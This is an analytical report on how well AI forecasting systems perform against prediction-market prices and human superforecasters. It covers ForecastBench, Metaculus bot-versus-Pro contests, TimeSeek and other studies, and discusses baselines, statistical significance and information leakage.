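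The second and third rows come from matched runs. ForecastBench asks its baseline models the same questions with and without the market price, and Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs from 30 runs. Giving models the price improved the median score in 29 of the 30 runs. But those models still scored almost three points worse than if they had simply copied the price, so on average their adjustments made the forecasts worse.

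The score of 51.5 may understate what AI can do without market prices, because these models had simple prompts and no search, and many of them are old. The four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested without search or prices had Brier scores equivalent to an index of about 57, although on a different set of questions.

Index values from different dates are not comparable, because *C* changes as questions are settled. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and their edge has not changed since. Their index still fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, because *C* rose by more than a third. The line for copying the due-date price fell from 76.31 to 72.26 over the same months.

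In the test of 527 entries by Dominus, mentioned earlier, 442 did significantly worse than the price after the correction for the number of tests, and none did significantly better. (The count of 442 is slightly higher than the 437 found without the correction. When most results are significant, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can be more lenient than a standard 95% interval.)

Dominus describes the 442 as having scored worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the due-date price, which is up to ten days newer. An entry that copied the shown price would have an average difference of about 0.008 and, with enough questions, would also count as significantly worse. The shown price is the fairer baseline for models without search. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than the shown price, and 239 scored no better than the due-date price.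 So about 75% or 88% of the entries seem to have added nothing to the market price, depending on which price the evaluator uses.

### Cassi and the superforecasters

Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to passing that test. Cassi had an edge of 0.022 over the due-date price, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The superforecasters had an edge of 0.017, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.035, which amounts to 17% less error than the market (0.083 against 0.100). Both results are still of interest because other people had singled out these forecasters before the analysis, and because both beat a newer price than the one they received.

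The superforecasters and Cassi also worked differently from the baseline models. The 39 superforecasters had nine days and could do their own research, and partway through they could read and discuss each other's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, Cassi breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number.

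The evidence on the superforecasters comes from 57 settled questions in one round. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, partly because the comparison between people and AI systems has become less reliable over time.

A high score also doesn't show how an entry reached it. Among the forecast sets with enough settled questions, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. Such close agreement suggests copying, but half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where most sensible forecasts would be close to the price anyway. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

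Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that nobody has examined whether the top AI systems forecast independently or rework market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it benefits from such doubts, but the objection is fair on the published evidence. *Not So Fast* also summarises a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system matched the market. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A system that forecasts this way will usually score about the same as the market.

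### Incremental information in nats

The gain in log-likelihood measures how much a forecast improves a prediction that already uses the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reports this gain in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The measurements cover 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, with 342 combinations of model and prompt and about 371,000 forecasts. After correction for small samples, the average gain was 0.0012 nats, or about 0.1% more probability on the actual outcome. The 23 superforecasters who answered enough market questions had an average gain of 0.091 nats, or about 9.5%. If the price needed no correction, a bettor who paid no fees and staked the ideal share of their bankroll on each question could expect the bankroll to grow at about those rates per question. Ordinary fees would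 probably wipe out a gain of 0.1%.

In a matched comparison, all 17 base models moved closer to the market price and became more accurate when they were given it. But the information their forecasts added beyond the price barely changed. It averaged 0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 nats with it, both before correcting for sample size. Their Brier scores therefore improved almost entirely because of the price itself.

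Newer models did no better. Those released by mid-2024 had an average gain of 0.0014 nats, and those released in 2026 had −0.0024. (A corrected gain can be negative by chance.) Bastani and colleagues found that the best models not given market prices were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year. These findings can both be true, because a model that gets better at working out what traders already know becomes more accurate without adding information that the price lacks.

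The human figure is much less certain, because it comes from only 56 questions in the one round with published human forecasts. To check whether the market was simply easier to beat on these questions, Vaticinus scored the models on the same 56. The superforecasters gained 0.084 nats over the market and the models lost 0.003, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.004 to 0.177. The preprint's headline ratio of about 75 to 1 means little, because it divides an uncertain number by one that is almost zero.

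Part of the superforecasters' advantage may also come from newer information. Vaticinus gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on these questions, while Dominus gives it 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round. The most likely explanation is that Vaticinus used the older, shown price. The superforecasters worked during the ten days after that price was saved, so they could have learned things that were reflected in the due-date price but not in the older one. Their median forecast beat the market by 0.044 Brier points in Vaticinus and by 0.017 in Dominus. On these figures, using the newer price removes more than half of their advantage. Some of the rest could come from correcting known biases in prices, which anyone could do.

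Most of the models in this study worked from a prompt alone or a prompt with a few news summaries. Outside teams also entered systems that do their own research, and these had a higher average gain, 0.0040 nats. The difference from the other models was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but it depended on one round, without which the research systems' average was close to zero. Several of these systems also search the live web, so some might have found information from after the forecasting date. Vaticinus offers the hypothesis that new information comes from research rather than from bigger models.

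### The AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster, a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater, provides a stronger test of that hypothesis. It runs about ten copies of a language model, each of which searches the news independently and uses the results to choose its next search. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements between the copies and runs further searches to resolve them. Finally, a formula moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

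*AIA Forecaster* tested how search and showing the market price affected forecasts on 76 market questions from ForecastBench's 2024 human round. That price alone had a Brier score of 0.096.

| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Without search, the model did worse than the market price even when it was shown that price, as did ForecastBench's baseline models. It did better than the market price when it could search, even without seeing the price. Blending the full system's forecast with the market price gave no further improvement.

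Three limitations weaken the evidence for this success. The researchers ran the test after the events, so search results could contain information from after the forecast date. They estimated that about 1.65% of results did, and a pessimistic adjustment for this raised the error on the whole benchmark by less than 1%. The price shown may also have been older than the news the system could find. Some of the 76 questions probably had no outcome yet, since Dominus counted only 57 settled questions in that round by August 2026. The original scoring compared unsettled questions with later prices.

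The second test used a harder market. The researchers took 322 contracts on politics, economics and technology from a large prediction market, each with a trading volume of at least 5,000 contracts. They asked for forecasts on five dates while each contract was open.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.132 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Blend of AIA Forecaster and price | 0.106 |

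Here the system had 14% more error than the price did, but the blend had about 4% less. The best blend gave the system a third of the weight (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47). That interval may be too narrow, because the five forecasts on each contract share one outcome and the report does not describe adjusting for this. The blend's score is more reassuring, because the researchers excluded each question when fitting the weights used to predict it, although they kept the other four forecasts on the same contract.

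A small live test in August 2025 ruled out look-ahead. On 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing search had a much larger effect, raising the system's score to 0.361, far worse than always forecasting 50%.

### Uncertain markets and nearly settled ones

Whether an AI system beats the price also depends on when the evaluator asks for the forecast. Yang and colleagues studied this with Prophet Arena, which draws its questions from Kalshi and gives every model the same news summaries and current market prices. On 1,367 events, 76% of them about sport, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. The other four models the paper highlights scored between 0.189 and 0.219.

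Despite the near-tie, betting one dollar on each contract according to GPT-5's forecasts returned an average of 94 cents. Part of this loss comes from fees, which make the Yes and No contracts on a question together cost slightly more than the dollar that the winning contract pays.

Several leading models were more accurate than the market long before the event. The market overtook them as the event approached, because traders reacted to news faster. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts from the last three hours because they argued that these test access to live information more than reasoning. The exclusion is sensible for studying the models, but it removes the period when the market was furthest ahead.

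The prices in the prompt make it difficult to tell how much of GPT-5's score comes from its own forecasting. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) avoided this problem by withholding prices. It tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, with and without web search. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With search, its skill score against the market price was 0.17 just after opening and −0.83 just before closing. Four of the ten models beat the price at the start, and none did at the end. Across all five points, every model did worse than the market, as did every average of two models' forecasts.

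The pattern was even clearer when Lee and colleagues grouped the forecasts by how certain the market was.

| Market price | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-235B | Models that beat the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.12 | 7 of 10 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 | 2 of 10 |
| 10–30% or 70–90% | −0.19 | −0.43 | −0.86 | 0 of 10 |
| Below 10% or above 90% | −0.69 | −1.07 | −1.50 | 0 of 10 |

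When Claude's forecast differed from the market price by more than 20 points, it was on the right side of the price 81% of the time for prices in the top row and 20% of the time for prices in the bottom row.

The top row is less impressive than it looks, because a price near 50% is almost the same baseline as a coin flip. In the whole dataset, 73% of the markets ended in No. The paper does not report outcomes separately for the uncertain markets, but if 73% of those also ended in No, always forecasting a 27% chance of Yes would have had a skill score of about 0.21 against a price of 50%, nearly as good as GPT-5.2's. A model could therefore have earned much of this score just by leaning towards No, on the general grounds that most proposed events don't happen.

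The skill score in the bottom row is exaggerated in the other direction. When the market is nearly certain and usually right, its Brier score is tiny, and dividing by it makes small errors look large. If the price scored 0.03, a skill score of −0.69 would correspond to a Brier score of about 0.05. That difference of about 0.02 matters to a trader but very little to most other users. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and each cell in the table is based on 100 to 267 forecasts from even fewer markets.

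Even so, the general pattern probably holds, because Dominus found it in the much larger ForecastBench data. The average forecaster there also did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%.

### Whether the model, the tools or the market explains the difference

The sharpest conflict is between the gain of about 0.001 nats for ordinary models and the AIA Forecaster's improvement on a liquid market. The two studies use different measures, but a rough conversion is possible. When a prediction changes slightly, the gain in nats is about the improvement in the Brier score divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. For the blend, this gives about 0.02 nats, well above the average for ordinary models and well below the superforecasters' figure. (The conversion assumes that the improvement was spread evenly over the questions and that the price needed no correction.)

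Tools explain a good part of this. The best evidence comes from tests that switched search on and off with the same model and questions. Search reduced the AIA Forecaster's error in both such tests, and in TimeSeek it improved the overall score of all ten models. But most of that improvement only brings a system closer to the market's accuracy, because a news search mostly finds what traders have already read. In the AIA Forecaster's live test, search reduced error by 0.261 and left the system about as accurate as the market price.

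But search lowered the score in 6 of TimeSeek's 50 combinations of model and time. On political questions, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (a skill score of −0.005) and did much worse with search (−0.484). Search helped all ten models on economic questions but only three on political ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the public web may hold less of the relevant information for some subjects than for others.

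The choice of market also affects the result. The AIA Forecaster had 22% less error than the market price on ForecastBench's questions but 14% more on the liquid contracts. ForecastBench's price is the weaker baseline because the benchmark includes sites without trading and the price it shows is ten days old. The two sets also differ in their dates and subjects, so liquidity may not explain the whole reversal. OpenAI's o3 did worse than the price on both sets, by 14% and 20%. Vaticinus calls ForecastBench's prices liquid, but because they are the weaker baseline, its finding that ordinary models added almost nothing to them is more striking.

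In TimeSeek, prices were easiest to beat just after a market opened, when few people may have traded. That fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that prices miss information nobody has yet had a financial incentive to gather. The large Kalshi profits that a start-up founder described to Astral Codex Ten would also fit, if they came from small contracts that few people watched. But new markets also tend to have more time left before the outcome, and none of these studies compares busy and quiet markets with the same amount of time left.

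The choice of model makes a clear difference when everything else is equal. In TimeSeek, with the same search tool, overall skill scores ranged from −0.07 for Claude Opus 4.5 to −0.62 for Qwen3-235B. The benefit of upgrading a good model is less clear. Li and colleagues found no significant improvement between versions of Claude, and Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than Opus 4.1, but none of those models could search. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are only about six months behind systems built for forecasting. If so, a new general model may soon match today's specialised systems without their extra software.

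For a user who can already see the price, the most promising use of a current system is to adjust prices that are uncertain or recently set and leave nearly settled ones alone. The AIA Forecaster's blend used one fixed weight for all questions. Giving the AI forecast less weight as the price approaches 0% or 100% might do better, but this would need testing on new questions, because weights chosen after seeing the TimeSeek results could easily fit only those 150 markets.

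## AI forecasts compared with expert forecasters

Many questions have no market price, and for those the most demanding baseline is usually a skilled human forecaster. Researchers have claimed since 2024 that AI systems can match one. How much such a claim means depends on which people the researchers chose and whether the AI and the humans answered the same questions with the same information.

### The claims of 2024

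In 2024, Halawi and colleagues published *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, and Schoenegger and colleagues wrote that a group of language models could rival the accuracy of a human crowd. Phan and colleagues made the strongest claim, titling their paper *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. A Twitter thread about that paper got more than half a million views within two days, according to FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*.

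FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems, objected that the papers presented their results too loosely and had misled the public. It disclosed that it had a stake in the question, since much of its work would be obsolete if a language model with a little added software could forecast better than people. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) argued more broadly for caution. The main weaknesses of the early evidence were leaked information, small samples and weak human comparisons.

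Leaks, a form of look-ahead, are hard to prevent when a system that can search the web is tested on past events. A page with an old date may include a later correction, and a search engine may rank old pages by what later proved important. Even the wording of a question can reveal the answer. If researchers in 2025 take "Will this happen before 2040?" from a list of settled questions, the answer must be yes, because nobody could settle it as no until 2040.

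Schoenegger and colleagues compared the combined forecast of 12 models with that of 925 people and found no significant difference, but their sample was small, at 31 questions. If the spread of scores were the same as in the earlier paired-test example, the standard error would be 0.012, so a true lead of 0.02 in Brier score could easily go unnoticed.

"Human-level" is a vague standard because it could describe a system anywhere between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives ForecastBench's overall index as 62.8 for an ordinary human forecast and 68.9 for superforecasters. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.138 and 0.097, so superforecasters have about 30% less error by that measure. Language models with no special tuning score just over 61, close to the ordinary forecast, while the best specialised system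 scores 68.8, close to superforecasters.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values, calculated assuming equal accuracy, were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's, all above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

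The institute cautions that the comparison with human forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and that rankings may shift as more questions resolve. It also considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, because the confidence intervals overlap so much.

A high p-value doesn't prove that AI and expert forecasters are equally accurate either. It means that the data would be unsurprising if they were, but in a small test the data would also be unsurprising if one side were somewhat better. To show that the two are about equally accurate, an evaluator has to decide how large a gap would matter and then show that the confidence interval excludes gaps of that size.

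In a hypothetical example, two AI systems compete against superforecasters in separate tests, and a gap of 0.01 in Brier score would matter.

| | Gap behind superforecasters | 95% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.002 | −0.015 to 0.019 | 0.41 |
| System B | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.001 |

System A is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and system B is significantly worse. Yet only B has been shown to be nearly as good as they are, because its confidence interval excludes any gap above 0.005, while A could be nearly 0.02 behind. Cassi has the same p-value as A.

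Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied that the race "ended two years ago". It mainly objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when, it says, the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. That slightly overstates their isolation, since they could read and discuss each other's forecasts partway through the round. Good Judgment normally has them discuss questions and revise their answers, and it cites a randomised trial in which teams did better than individuals. If this usual method is more accurate, a system that matches the 2024 scores hasn't matched the forecasts Good Judgment sells.

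The age of the human scores matters mainly because the questions have changed. No superforecaster has answered any of the questions Cassi answered, so the difficulty adjustment can compare them with Cassi only through other forecasters and the market prices. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that each layer of adjustment adds uncertainty. It also mentions that AI developers get several attempts, which makes it more likely that one of their entries comes out ahead by luck.

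Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, but that board scores only dataset questions. The institute says language models may have an advantage on these because answering them largely involves looking up data and finding base rates. It regards market questions as a better test of human-like skill, and Cassi was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on them. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are much the same as dataset questions. One of its examples is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data.

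A new round with superforecasters, planned for autumn 2026, would settle part of this dispute, but it appears to have reported no results by early December. Harford wrote in October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and on 19 November Alexander still cited the July report as evidence of parity. The new round will also raise the question of whether superforecasters may use AI. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), top forecasters already use it to find information and check their analysis. A ban would allow a cleaner comparison between humans and AI, but the superforecasters would be less like the experts a client would hire.

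### Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals

In its reply, Good Judgment noted that Metaculus had kept its human comparison up to date, and that Metaculus's professional forecasters had led the AI systems "by a large margin" in every contest. By September the margin was much smaller, as Metaculus reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

Metaculus has bots and expert forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time, so the comparison needs no adjustment for question difficulty. The experts are ten "Pros", whom Metaculus selects for their forecasting record and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In the spring 2026 contest, they answered 99 questions, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on a certain date. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots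 answered in the last hour and a half of that time and couldn't see what the Pros had said.

Metaculus combines the ten Pros' forecasts into one and does the same for ten bots, using the median on yes-or-no questions. It chooses the bots by their scores on a separate set of about 200 questions. With 173 bots taking part, choosing the ten with the best scores on the 99 shared questions would have included some that were merely lucky.

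If the event happens, the bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 75%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(60/75), or −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(40/25), or +47. An average of zero means the teams did equally well, and an average of −1 means the bots gave about 1% less probability to what happened than the Pros did.

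| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |
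| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its interval in the table is estimated from the p-value. The last column is a rough conversion because the contests also include numerical questions.

The Pros won three of the first four seasons by a statistically significant margin. In the second quarter of 2025, the p-value was 0.00001 (Metaculus). It was 0.247 in spring 2026 and 0.935 that summer, but the spring figure is one-sided, counting only results that favour the Pros, while the summer figure counts gaps in either direction. Doubling the spring figure to about 0.49 makes the two comparable.

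The summer gap is closer to zero than the spring gap but less certain, with an implied standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in the spring. The summer result is compatible with a lead of about six points for either team, and its p-value of 0.935 doesn't mean that the teams are 93.5% likely to be equal. Even the more precise spring test had little chance of finding a small difference. If the Pros were truly two points better, an interval as wide as the spring one would include zero about four times out of five.

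There is much better evidence that the gap has shrunk. The intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, and chance probably doesn't explain a change of nearly 19 points. Easier questions could explain some of it, since teams' scores tend to be closer when the answers are fairly obvious. But the bots probably did improve a lot. Metaculus's own bots, which all use the same simple prompt, had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament. In spring 2026 none of them did, so outside developers seem to have gained something from their research tools and other software as well as from newer models.

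The Pros scored higher than the bots on 64% of the spring questions. If each team had an even chance of winning any question, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, so the split doesn't show that the Pros were more accurate. A team can win most questions just by being more confident. If many events each have a 90% chance of happening, a team that says 95% beats a team that says 90% by 5 points on nine questions out of ten, but loses by 69 points on the tenth. Its average is about 2 points worse.

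### How team size changes the result

The near-tie is between a team of bots and the Pro team, and an individual bot does worse. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding more bots lowered the score until it levelled off at about 50 bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, slightly worse than the top ten did in 2024, because a median over hundreds of entries gives most of the weight to mediocre ones.

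In the spring, nine of the ten Pros had higher total scores than every individual bot on the shared questions. In the summer, four did, and the Pros took six of the top ten places. The gap between the Pro and bot teams was smaller than the gap between individuals, probably because combining forecasts helped the bots more. The Pros had already seen each other's forecasts, so they had fewer separate errors left to cancel out.

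A reader could therefore conclude from the same season either that AI has matched professional forecasters or that most professionals still beat every AI system. The team result is more relevant to a user who can run several leading bots, and the individual ranking is more relevant to one who plans to rely on a single bot. Metaculus sells its Pros' services, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the bots' performance, although it also promotes its bot tournaments.

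### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. De Neufville gives the standings of the summer Cup on 20 August, while it was still running:

| Place | Forecaster | Points |
|---|---|---|
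| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 588 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

Bots held five of the top ten places. In November, Alexander cited the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance".

De Neufville works with Preseen, but he says that the recent tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests, and that they don't establish that AI systems are the equals of people. If the Cup adds up points across questions, as Metaculus's bot tournaments do, it rewards entrants for answering every question, which takes a person much more effort than it takes a bot. With about fifty questions, luck can also easily decide the order of the leading entries, though the leading bots had done well before. Laertes and manticAI had both qualified for Metaculus's ten-bot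 team in the spring, and Cassi had come sixth in the full bot tournament.

A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks he overestimated the importance of judgement that is hard to quantify. People often rely on such judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but a bot can do the analysis. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopia's official election results in Amharic.

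### The Financial Times test on interest rates

Interest-rate decisions are one of the few subjects on which AI forecasts can be compared with both expert forecasts and a market price. In the *Financial Times* test mentioned earlier, an AI system matched the market on the US Federal Reserve's decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the test was retrospective, with controls to keep the AI from knowing the outcomes, and the newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong. Any leak would have helped the AI, so leaks can't explain why it did no better than the market.

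Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. It is an interested party, but the newspaper's journalists have published similar findings. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes one of their articles and reports that superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. According to its *Monetary Policy Radar*, they also beat the market in 2023.

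Forecasts for the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting show how small the differences in score can be. The superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI dropped below 90% before moving closer to the others. The Federal Reserve cut its rate, so the superforecasters' squared error was zero. If the market's forecast was 92%, its squared error was only 0.0064. Without a cut, the superforecasters' error would have been 1 and the market's about 0.85. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% therefore improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance of a cut is above 96%.

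The Federal Reserve normally makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the 30% figure rests on about 16 of them. If events that forecasters call certain fail to happen 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance of seeing no failure in 16 attempts. Some of the superforecasters' lead could therefore come from overconfidence that has not yet led to a miss. Evidence from other central banks would help. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares the superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 recent rate decisions and concludes that Polymarket's claim to be the most accurate does not hold up. The company was testing its own product, but it used matched questions.

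The superforecasters also clearly beat the market in one case when it was badly wrong, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. Futures prices swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates, but the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI system that relies on market prices cannot resist this kind of overreaction, because its forecasts move with the market. This criticism is fair for the system in the test, which listed market trackers among its main sources, but it applies less to systems that forecast without looking at prices.

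### Equal to the experts but not better than the price

On the Federal Reserve's decisions, the AI matched the market price but not the experts. An AI can also match the experts but not the market price when a test's score combines questions that have a market price with questions that don't, as ForecastBench's overall score does. In this invented example, the test weights both kinds of question equally.

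| | Brier score on dataset questions | Brier score on market questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.095 |
| AI system | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.095 |
| Market price | – | 0.10 | – |

Averaged over all questions, the AI system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. But on the prediction market questions, the superforecasters are more accurate than the market price and the AI system is less accurate. The equal averages are therefore not useful to someone who trades on those markets.

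Statistical uncertainty can have a similar effect when all the questions have a market price. In Dominus's figures for the 2024 round, the superforecasters' median scored 0.083 and the market price scored 0.100. Suppose an AI system scores 0.092 on the same questions, and its difference from each of the other two has a standard error of 0.009. The one-sided p-value is about 0.16 against the superforecasters and 0.19 against the market price. One evaluator could correctly report that the system is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and another that it is statistically indistinguishable from the market price. The first result therefore doesn't imply that the system shares the superforecasters' lead over the market.

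For questions without a market, an AI system that matched experts would be valuable even if it could never beat a market price. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. But the evidence that AI matches experts comes from ordinary questions about whether something will happen, and decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they choose one policy or another. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested questions of that kind about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

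## When an informed baseline misleads

A system that loses to a strong baseline may still forecast well. A market price may reflect news that the system had no access to, or the outcome may have been almost unpredictable. Other market prices are poor forecasts, so a system can beat them without much skill.

### Prices that reflect newer information

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, published in July 2026, Igor Douven asked 15 language models to estimate the probabilities of events listed on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models could not search the web, so they had no information from after their training data ended. On the main set of 208 questions, their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, where lower is better, while the market's closing price scored 0.098. The closing price reflected later news, so Douven also used the price at each model's training cut-off.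 At the latest cut-off, August 2025, the price scored 0.132, which made the models' error about twice the market's rather than 2.7 times.

This second comparison still gives the market an advantage. About 156 of the 208 questions had resolved before August 2025, and for those the "price at cut-off" is just the last price before the answer came out. Only the other 52 questions can account for the difference between 0.098 and 0.132, so on those the price at cut-off must have scored about 0.136 worse than the closing price. If the closing price was as accurate on these 52 as on the whole set, the price at cut-off scored about 0.23, barely better than always saying 50%. The models' average scored 0.313 on a partly different set of 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025. The market therefore probably did have an advantage on open questions, but closer to a quarter less error than half.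 (The models had an advantage of their own on the older questions, because they may have seen the answers in training.)

When nobody had bet on a question before the cut-off, Douven used the market's opening probability, which the question's creator sets and which is 50% by default. A baseline labelled "market price" can therefore be a default value that reflects no bets. The opening probability was used on about 55 questions (26%) for the four models with the earliest cut-offs, and on 13 of the 52 questions (25%) still open at the August 2025 cut-off.

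Early prices were also less accurate in general, which makes older models look better than they are.

| Model | Training cut-off | Model's Brier score | Price at cut-off | Model's error relative to the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | March 2023 | 0.413 | 0.230 | 1.80 times |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | September 2024 | 0.328 | 0.204 | 1.61 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.273 | 0.132 | 2.06 times |

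In the last column, Mistral scores better than Sonnet, although its error on the same questions was about 50% higher. A skill score ranks forecasters in the same order as their error only when they share a baseline, and here each model has its own. Douven repeated the comparison without the questions on which the price had not yet moved. Every model still did worse than the market, so the missing bets don't explain the market's lead.

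A market price can reflect information that no honest forecaster could get. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that bets on the Venezuelan politician María Corina Machado surged a few hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize, and that Norwegian officials investigated. If somebody leaked the result, we can't judge an AI system's reasoning by the fact that its forecast was less accurate than the market's.

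### When little is left to gain

A system may also fail to beat a strong baseline because there is little room to improve on it. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves, Watts and Pennock, 2010) compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The model for American football used home advantage and the two teams' records, and the model for films used the number of screens showing a film and its Google search volume. The markets had only about 3% less error on football and 6% less on films. If the rest of the error is due to luck, an AI system that ties with the market may already be close to the best possible accuracy.

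Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) replies that such small percentages can hide real differences in skill. They are reductions in root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), and much of that error is due to luck for every forecaster. In football, the model with team records improved by 0.8 on one given only which team was at home. The market improved by another 0.4, half as much as the gain from knowing how good the two teams were.

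A forecaster whose error is only a few per cent lower than the market's can still make a large profit. Suppose, as an invented example, that every price on a market is 50 cents. A forecaster gives half of the events a 64% chance and the other half a 36% chance, and both figures are correct. The forecaster's root-mean-square error is 0.48, only 4% below the market's 0.50. But the forecaster can buy contracts for 50 cents that are worth 64 cents on average, a return of 28% before fees. The forecasts for the events that go on to happen average only 54%. Alexander roughly estimates that the best possible AI would average between 54% and 62% on such events when the market price is 50 cents.

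Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Football leagues use rules such as salary caps to keep teams evenly matched, which might leave a market little to predict. So the researchers looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one, which made up 37% of the total. The error was 15.1 points for the home-advantage model, 13.5 for the model with team records and 13.0 for the TradeSports market, so the market's error was still less than 4% below that of the model with team records.

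This doesn't settle the argument, because nobody knows the lowest achievable error. The market removed 72% of the avoidable squared error left by the model with team records if that minimum was 12.8 points, but only 16% if it was 10 points.

Alexander argues that world events are more predictable than sport. The best human forecasters on Metaculus improve on a coin flip by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. But a coin flip is a much easier baseline to beat for world events, because most of them don't happen. On the Polymarket questions that Li and colleagues used, simply forecasting the base rate gained 0.034. If Metaculus's questions are similar, about a quarter of the 0.13 takes no skill. The remainder is still more than twice the figure for sport, which supports Alexander. However, it doesn't show how much the forecasters add to a simple statistical model, because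 that would require running such a model on the same questions.

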